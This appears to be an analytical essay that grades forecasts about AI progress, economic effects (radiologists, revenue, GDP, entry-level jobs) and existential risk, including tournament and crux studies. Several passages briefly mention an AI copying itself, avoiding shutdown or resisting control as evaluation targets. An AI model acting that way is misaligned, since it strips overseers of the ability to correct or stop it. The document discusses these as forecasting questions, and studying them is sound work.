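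Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did best. He expected algorithmic progress to be faster than Cotra assumed, and got both the cause and the direction right, though he had two more years of data. He also criticised her for entering key inputs as single values instead of distributions, which made the model's results too certain. If algorithmic progress is anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold a year, the simple calculation gives a wait of 13 to 22 years, so readers could have seen from a range how much the result depended on that one input.

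### The AI Futures Model's surprise

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model uses distributions for its parameters and includes the feedback from AI to AI research. In August 2026 the group improved its method for estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The earlier method relied on METR's time horizons and had "huge weaknesses", according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough.

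The group's new favourite measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group estimated how fast uplift's excess over 1 doubles, then extrapolated. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the excess doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months and 3 after a year. The group said it was somewhat more confident because of the new methods.

Less than three months later, METR published its findings from inside Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues used them to estimate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone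 than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%, and according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median had been about 2030.

The authors treated the surprise as a failure and looked for causes in both the model's parameters and its structure, although one event with a 4% chance does not prove that a model is wrong. They called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The first candidate they list concerns coding ability just short of an Automated Coder. If AI that can do most coding speeds up research more than the model allows before full automation, that would be a plausible fault in the model's structure.

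They also ran the replacement test backwards, starting from an output instead of observed inputs. They kept only the simulated futures that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 and looked at what those had in common. In the typical one, AI's research taste (its skill at choosing which experiments are worth running) had matched that of a median human researcher by September. This result is useful because outsiders could in principle check it. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in these futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the futures they had kept.

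Filtering the runs in this way keeps the model's structure, which may be the faulty part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster was 90% confident in a model that gave an event a 4% chance, and put the other 10% on a better model that would have given it 30%. After the event, confidence in the first model should fall to (0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3), or about 55%. A forecaster who only filters the runs still acts as though it were 100%. Adding several simpler extrapolations partly made up for this. They gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, all later than the filtered model's.

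### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The size of the surprise depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's figure of 80% was a guess, but METR had confidently ruled out one other explanation. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) proposes another rival explanation, experimental compute, which companies use to try out ideas rather than to train the final model. METR's finding about training compute therefore doesn't rule it out. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's conclusions, but he changed his mind after further thought. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly argue that progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more. That is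 what one would expect if some of the extra speed came from companies spending more.

If more experimental compute explains half of what METR attributed to AI, AI's contribution falls from 1.7-fold to about 1.3-fold (2 to the power of 0.4). According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so this change would turn his forecast from clearly wrong to nearly right. The grade of each forecast therefore depends on a guess about how much of the speedup came from compute, which outsiders can't check. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

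A better test would compare companies whose experimental compute grew at similar rates but whose AI systems differed in ability. If the companies with weaker AI sped up just as much, Tadepalli's explanation would look stronger. Forecasters could record now which result they expect.

Zvi's less technical explanation is that many people who changed their forecasts after METR's findings were making up for earlier failures to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that their research was accelerating, and when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. This criticism is fair to anyone who still expected little acceleration in October, but less fair to the group behind the AI Futures Model, which published its forecast in August, before Anthropic's estimate.

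### The right year by another route

The AI 2027 scenario could still be right about timing but wrong about mechanism. For much of 2026, its authors expected the main events to happen later than in the scenario, but by November their forecast had returned to 2027. If a superhuman AI researcher does appear that year, a scorecard that checks only dates will mark the scenario correct, even if the development came about in a different way.

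A grader of mechanisms would also check how AI came to take over research. The model behind the scenario relied heavily on coding time horizons, which it projected would lengthen until AI could take over engineers' work. Naam argues that these measurements favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on messier, real research work. The scenario could therefore be right about the date but wrong about part of the mechanism. This would happen if AI took over research on schedule because its judgement about experiments improved, or because companies ran vast numbers of cheap experiments, while the time horizon for real work stayed well below the scenario's curve.

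AI 2027 also needs a separate grade for its next step, in which superintelligence follows within months of automated AI research. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who doubt the next step usually expect delays from outside the laboratory, such as the time needed to collect data in other fields, and METR's findings at Anthropic don't cover those delays. If automated researchers arrive in 2027 but superintelligence takes another ten years, the scenario will have been right about the first step and badly wrong about the second.

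## Forecasts of AI's economic effects, graded three ways

Delays outside the laboratory also matter for forecasts of AI's economic effects. Such forecasts combine a claim about what AI will be able to do with a claim about how employers, customers and regulators will respond, and a forecaster can be right about the technology but wrong about the response. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists is a good forecast to grade because he made it ten years ago.

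### Hinton and the radiologists

*Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* gives a fuller, slightly paraphrased version of Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. He said it was "just completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years because it "can get a lot more experience", but that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger graded only the five-year claim, not the ten-year possibility, which ran out in November 2026.

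The economist Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators would behave.

AI got better at reading scans, but its uses are still narrow. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explains that most radiology models look for a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even part of a day's work. Developers need millions of labelled images to train a reliable model, and for many conditions they don't have enough. The tools still save time. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes one at the Mayo Clinic that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

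Meanwhile, hospitals wanted more radiologists. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the American radiologist workforce grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025. Gans reports that in 2025 American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2025 average higher, at $571,000.

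One reason is that radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. They spend the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Suppose this other work grows in proportion to the number of scans. If AI halved diagnosis time, each scan would take a sixth less of a radiologist's time, so hospitals would need as many radiologists as before if they did 20% more scans. Even if AI did all the diagnosis, 50% more scans would be enough. Regulation and insurance also slow the change. Developers need new approval when they retrain an approved model, and insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients.

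Hinton has commented on the forecast at least twice. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong on timing but not direction. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called himself "way early" and gave two reasons. Cheaper readings had led to more scans, which he had not expected, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he thinks radiologists will keep doing other work and doesn't know whether there will be fewer of them.

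| Claim | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Right | Missed at five years and probably at ten | Partly right, because AI learns from more scans than any person sees, but many conditions have too few labelled images |
| Hospitals will not need new radiologists | Wrong | No delay to measure unless numbers fall | Wrong, because he treated reading scans as the whole job and the number of scans as fixed |

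The ten-year verdict is only probable, because Hinton never said how to measure "better". His defence that only the timing was off works for image analysis but not for the radiologist's job as a whole, since advice to stop training radiologists can't have been about that one task. He also told Big Technology that he had made the remark in a hospital lecture and hadn't thought of it as public, but Gans links to a video in which Hinton says it on stage with two other well-known AI researchers. The recording is better evidence than his memory, though he may have had another occasion in mind.

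Gans's own book, *Prediction Machines*, did better on the mechanism. It listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, such as choosing the image and overriding the machine. But it left open whether radiologists would fill those roles, so it made no scorable claim about direction.

Gans thinks the radiologists' success should make people more confident about other jobs, because theirs had seemed so clearly at risk, but that doesn't follow for jobs with less varied work or less room for demand to grow. Hinton now expects AI to replace call-centre workers, because making calls cheaper to answer won't lead people to make many more of them. Goldman Sachs found call-centre employment 39% below its historical trend in the United States and 27% below it in Germany, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. The bank cautioned that AI may not be the only cause.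 Hinton gave no date for this forecast in that part of the interview, so a grader would need to ask him for one before scoring it.

### Revenue

AI companies' revenue is much easier to grade. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 got the direction right but was too low by a factor of 1.9. The mechanism should stay ungraded, because a median of many people's numbers doesn't include a reason for the forecast.

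A forecaster who extended the 2025 growth rate into 2026 would again have been too low. Epoch AI's corrected starting figure implies that revenue grew 4.75-fold in 2025, to $30.4 billion. Seven more months at that rate would have taken it to about $75 billion. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites Financial Times figures for July 2026 of $65 billion for Anthropic and over $40 billion for OpenAI, which means those two companies alone had passed $105 billion.

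High revenue at AI companies doesn't mean that the economy is producing more, so forecasts of economic growth need separate evidence. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and saves $1 million on temporary staff who then find no other work, the AI company's revenue rises but the firm handles no more cases.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP because companies spend money building data centres, or because people who use AI produce more. Forecasters who predict "growth from AI" often don't say which they mean.

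In 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP in the first half of the year but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. He cautioned that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, perhaps making up for about half of the boom's contribution (Fortune, 2025).

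The 92% is an accounting share, which doesn't allow for what would have happened without the AI boom. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the boom's effect by simulating it in the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But Furman assumed that imports supplied 75% of this extra spending, and imports add nothing to US GDP. The remaining 25% is about 0.3% of GDP, which matches the simulation's estimate of how much the building boom has raised output. Including the stock market boom that came with it raises the estimate to 0.6%. That 0.6% built up over more than two years, so it added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

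Someone who predicted in 2024 that AI would raise US growth was therefore right about direction. If they expected the growth to come from more productive workers, they were wrong about the mechanism, because Furman's 0.6% comes entirely from construction, equipment and share prices. He left productivity out of the simulation and calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

How long the growth lasts depends partly on its source. Furman estimates that if data-centre spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the boost to output will level off too, at about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If the boom ended and AI companies' share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Productivity gains from using AI could outlast the boom. Graders can't check the 0.3% directly because GDP without the data centres can't be observed. They can check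 the import share, and readers can change Furman's assumptions and rerun the simulation.

The recent rise in US productivity may not be an effect of AI. Output per hour worked rose by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares this with a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that grew by only 0.07%. The bank measures total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and equipment combined, and adjusts it for how hard firms work their existing staff and machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on productivity had been small so far. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

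### Why productivity estimates differ tenfold

Economists disagree widely about how much the use of AI will eventually add to productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main estimates. Daron Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) expect 0.5 to 1.3 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate would make the economy 0.7% more productive, and Aghion and Bunel's would make it 5% to 14% more productive.

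Both estimates start from the tasks people do at work. Acemoglu concludes that most of the tasks AI could affect are low in value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. Aghion and Bunel start from a study of the tasks that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do with the help of other software. They then vary how many tasks are profitable to automate and how widely firms adopt AI. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this kind of estimate is calculated.

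| Link | Cautious case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work, by value, that AI could do | 20% | 50% |
| Share of that work firms actually automate | 25% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on automated work | 15% | 25% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (the product) | 0.75% | 6.25% |

No assumption differs by more than a factor of 2.5, but the resulting growth forecasts differ by a factor of more than eight. Two economists who roughly agree on every assumption can therefore forecast very different growth, and a grader who looks only at growth won't know which assumption was wrong.

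Data from 2026 can be used to test some of these links. AI can now do much more than GPT-4 could, as Anthropic's figures for its own code illustrate, so any estimate that assumed AI's abilities would stay at an earlier level probably set the first link too low. Limited adoption still restricts the gains. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms were not using AI very intensively or at all. Average savings are harder to measure, because a firm that saves an hour may not turn it into extra output.

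The 0.07% growth in total factor productivity matches Acemoglu's figure of 0.07 points but doesn't confirm it. His figure covers only the growth that AI would add, while the San Francisco figure covers one year's growth from all causes. If AI had added a full point, something else must have subtracted almost as much, which seems unlikely but possible. One weak year is also weak evidence against a higher estimate if gains arrive late, as economists often argue they did with electricity. So far, the evidence favours low estimates for the present but doesn't settle the ten-year forecasts.

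Aghion and Bunel add that the gains will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest such automation may have started in AI research. To test the claim for the whole economy, a grader would need similar evidence from other fields, such as drug development or materials science.

### What expert panels expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners also surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast growth, productivity, wealth inequality and labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). They gave forecasts based on their overall beliefs, and then forecasts for each of three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses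 people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58% | 55% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The AI experts forecast faster growth in that scenario than the economists did, at 5.3% a year by the late 2040s. Labor force participation was about 62.6% in 2025, and the economists attributed roughly half of its fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

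This design makes mechanisms easier to grade because it separates errors about AI's abilities from errors about the economic effects of those abilities. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they disagreed about economic effects. If that is right, better forecasts of AI progress would resolve little of the disagreement. The survey also asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge closest to reality, and the panel's judgment would give the institute a way to decide whether to void the forecasts for the rapid scenario.

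None of these forecasts has resolved, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The institute's 2022 tournament also included questions on labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of US GDP. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists both as due in 2030.

The institute's monthly panel should produce some results sooner. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts' median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. A prediction market on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, lists the panel's forecasts for 2025 (4%) and 2027 (8%). The market will resolve using a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study that an appointed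 panel selects.

Other forecasters expect the effects to differ greatly by occupation. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes Metaculus forecasts that the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least exposed will grow by 4.6%. The forecasters also expect the working week to fall from 38 hours to 34, but they warn that people might stay at work and do less, in which case reported hours would understate the change.

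### Half of entry-level office jobs

On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported Dario Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast stays open until May 2030. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score.

Few experts expected anything so large. The median forecast from the institute's monthly panel was 2% growth in white-collar employment by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The economists in the other survey expected only 6% unemployment, even in the rapid scenario. But a small rise in total white-collar employment would not refute the first half of Amodei's forecast, because companies could add experienced staff while cutting junior jobs.

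In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. His claim is compatible with Amodei's warnings, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's deadline was almost four years away, though Fortune (2026) described the two as in sharp tension. Unemployment was 4.1% in June 2026, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). A rise to 10% would put roughly 10 million more Americans out of work.

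The strongest sign of an effect on young workers comes from the payroll records of millions of Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. By June 2026, employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Employers had mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissed people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

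The 19% gap reflects a fall of about 11% in the exposed group's employment since November 2022 and growth of about 10% in the less exposed group's (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Amodei's forecast is about lost jobs, so the 11% fall is more relevant than the gap, and some of that fall came before he made it. The gap was 15% in July 2025. If it kept widening by 4 points every 11 months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, still short of half, though more capable AI could make it widen faster.

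The cause is also uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they excluded technology firms and adjusted for interest rates and remote work, and that the declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. But the gap shrank when they adjusted for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widespread. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar decline among young workers but no link to whether their employers had adopted AI. This finding tests the mechanism more directly and counts against AI as the main cause, at least in Denmark.

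Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not searching. Both American studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a restaurant leaves the exposed occupations without becoming unemployed. This could happen on a large scale, and Amodei would then be right about entry-level jobs but wrong about unemployment.

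Graders should therefore grade the two numbers separately and also test the claimed cause. Amodei gave no resolution criteria, so the tests below are suggestions.

| Part of the forecast | What would settle it | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of 10–20% | The official US rate averages at least 10% over any three months before June 2030 | 4.1% |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in a fixed list of office occupations falls to half its May 2025 level by then | Down about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI |
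| AI as the cause | Junior jobs fall much more at firms that adopted AI than at similar firms that didn't | Disputed |

A recession unrelated to AI could push unemployment above 10%, making the forecast right about the number but wrong about the mechanism. Graders could record a hit on either number in any month, but they can't record a miss before June 2030.

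## Slow feedback

Graders can settle Amodei's forecast about jobs by the middle of 2030. Many other AI safety forecasts concern catastrophes that the forecaster considers unlikely and that might be decades away. Small differences between such forecasts can matter a great deal. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in autumn 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10% instead of 1%. But only a very long record can show which number is better.

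Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of events a 1% chance and another gives each of them 10%. Each time an event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. If the events are independent, these ratios multiply, so the first forecaster's lead passes 20 to 1 only after 32 non-events (1.1³² is about 21). At one question a year, that takes 32 years. A single event would then cut the lead from 21 to 1 to about 2 to 1, because the second forecaster gave it ten times the probability. Reaching 20 to 1 between forecasts of 0.1% and 1% takes about 330 non-events.

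Changing the scoring rule doesn't make up for the missing evidence. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer the logarithmic score for rare catastrophes because a forecaster who calls an event impossible can never recover if it happens. But under that score the 1% forecaster gains only 0.095 with each non-event and loses 2.3 with an event, so feedback is still slow. They also reject a rule, favored by some scholars, that would punish underestimates of catastrophe more than overestimates, because it would mix advocacy with accuracy. They suggest that policymakers instead start from honest forecasts and then apply their own caution.

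Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments run for US intelligence agencies, which Tetlock and colleagues explain used easier questions that could be settled soon, about events that experts had put between 10% and 90% likely. They accept that there are good statistical reasons to expect methods that improve such forecasts to help less as events become rarer, and say that nobody had tested where the benefit runs out. Their critics argue that it could take centuries to learn who is well calibrated about catastrophes, and that even then the evidence would come from a single run of history. Tetlock and colleagues reply that governments can't prepare for every danger, so anyone who decides which ones deserve money is already relying on probabilities, whether or not they write them down.

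### When 32 questions count as four

The figure of 32 assumes that the events are independent, and AI outcomes rarely are. One advance in training methods can raise scores in mathematics, coding and hacking together. A common rule of thumb for n results that all have the same correlation ρ with each other is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 32 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent questions is 32 / 7.2, or about 4.4. That many independent non-events would favour the 1% forecaster by only about 1.5 to 1. Adding questions hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.2, or 5. If either all of the events or none of them would happen, 32 non-events provide no more evidence than one.

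Correlation also makes it hard to interpret a run of misses. Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from forecasting researchers. Some treat the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one big correlated failure, which even good forecasters will sometimes have. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts slightly, works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the finding that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and data).

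If the misses were one piece of bad luck, future errors should include both overestimates and underestimates. If the method is at fault, superforecasters who keep using it should go on underestimating AI. But errors over the next few years will also be correlated, so they may add only one or two more pieces of evidence.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to connect short-range forecasting accuracy with views on catastrophe began in 2022. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 172 questions ranged from what would happen within a couple of years to whether humans would go extinct by 2100.

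The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Few participants changed their minds. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after extinction, and survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99 / 0.94, or about 1.05 to 1.

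The numbers may also depend on the format of the question. In the comments on that announcement, a reader pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants. If a forecaster's number changes that much with the format, it is hard to know which belief a grader would be scoring.

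By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four of them were about AI benchmarks, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
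| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. If a single cause, such as unexpectedly fast progress in language models, produced all four, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1, as much as one typical result would.

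Climate technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than both groups forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

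Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" does well on such questions for the same reason that predicting "no tornado" did in Finley's day, but it would have predicted the AI benchmarks poorly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

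### Do better forecasters fear AI less?

The institute then checked whether participants who had been more accurate in the short run held different views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the tournament doesn't show that the best forecasters think extinction is either likely or unlikely.

That doesn't make 1% and 6% equally plausible, because the result concerns who holds each view, not the arguments for it. It also doesn't show that accuracy and these views are unrelated. Even with all 169 participants in the analysis, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also affects the accuracy scores, which rest on 38 partly correlated questions. If half the variation in those scores were due to luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14 and would probably not be significant.

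A clear correlation would also have been hard to interpret, because someone can be good at predicting the price of hydrogen and bad at judging whether an AI will resist control. The relevant test compares short-run and long-run accuracy, and the institute plans to do this in stages, with questions that resolve in 2030 and 2050. One question for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which avoids having to define AGI. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

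In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the tournament participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They see this as consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, and doing so more freely when no embarrassing result is due soon. A simpler explanation is that people who expect the danger to come from AI far more capable than today's have no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so it can't show which is right.

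### Questions chosen to divide the camps

Forecasters can get feedback before 2100 by looking for a crux, a question that resolves soon and whose answer would change their minds about the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with eleven experts concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover) fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts gave reasons other than the debate, such as policymakers' new attention to AI risk.

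One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would change their views. A "no" would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without such abilities appearing. The answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

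The institute illustrates how informative the better questions were for each side. A concerned participant who starts at 25% picks an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25%, because a consistent forecaster can't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. A sceptic who starts at 1% picks a different event, also with a 20% chance, and rises to 3.37% if it happens or drops to 0.41% if it doesn't. If both events happened, the two participants would almost agree, but each thinks their own event is unlikely.

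If each crux removed 5% of the remaining gap, halving it would take about 13 cruxes. That estimate is optimistic because the cruxes are likely to be correlated, and the study didn't measure by how much. People who disagree this strongly probably have no single question that would settle the matter, since they would already disagree less if they did.

In the study, the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities were not strong cruxes. These make up much of what graders can score, so a forecaster could do very well on revenue and benchmarks without giving either camp much reason to change its mind about catastrophe.

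Part of the dispute was about timing. When the institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Grades issued this century can do little to distinguish the sceptics' position from a forecast that AI will never displace humans in this way.

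Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a way to compare candidate near-term questions before any of them resolves. Forecasters estimate the chance of a distant event twice, once assuming the near-term question resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no. The evidence ratio is the gap between the two average estimates divided by the typical spread of opinion within each. In their illustration, forecasters put the chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 at 45% if AI becomes strong at programming by 2030, and at 10% if it doesn't. If the spread of opinion were 10 points in both cases, the ratio would be 3.5. For a question about whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, it would be close to zero. The ratio is useful for discarding irrelevant questions, but it measures what forecasters believe, so a question based on a mistaken theory that they all share would also score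 well.

### Scoring against other forecasters

Forecasts can be scored sooner if they are compared with other people's answers instead of with events. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which an organiser splits people with strong records into two separate groups. Each person tries to predict the other group's median, and the closest win the largest prizes. Forecasters can then get feedback on a question about 2100 within days.

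People rewarded for giving the same forecast may agree on a convenient answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, give the first figure a web search finds, or do the hard work and arrive at 500 million. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect careful people to reach the same answer, their best choice is to do the work too.

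In a randomised experiment on questions with known outcomes, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored against reality, and both beat a control group that was accountable to neither standard. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but weaker evidence about distant catastrophes, where careful people may all share a blind spot.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters could win a prize for predicting the other superforecasters' forecasts. One who privately gave AI a 30% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, but knew the others' forecasts, would have had to report about 2% to win. Until the result was known three years later, the scoring would have rewarded agreement with the consensus.

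*Reciprocal Scoring* addresses the case where a forecaster knows something that others don't. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it. But this again assumes independence. Fifty people who read the same sources may all miss the fact, and they are less likely to come across unusual reasoning about AI than an untranslated article.

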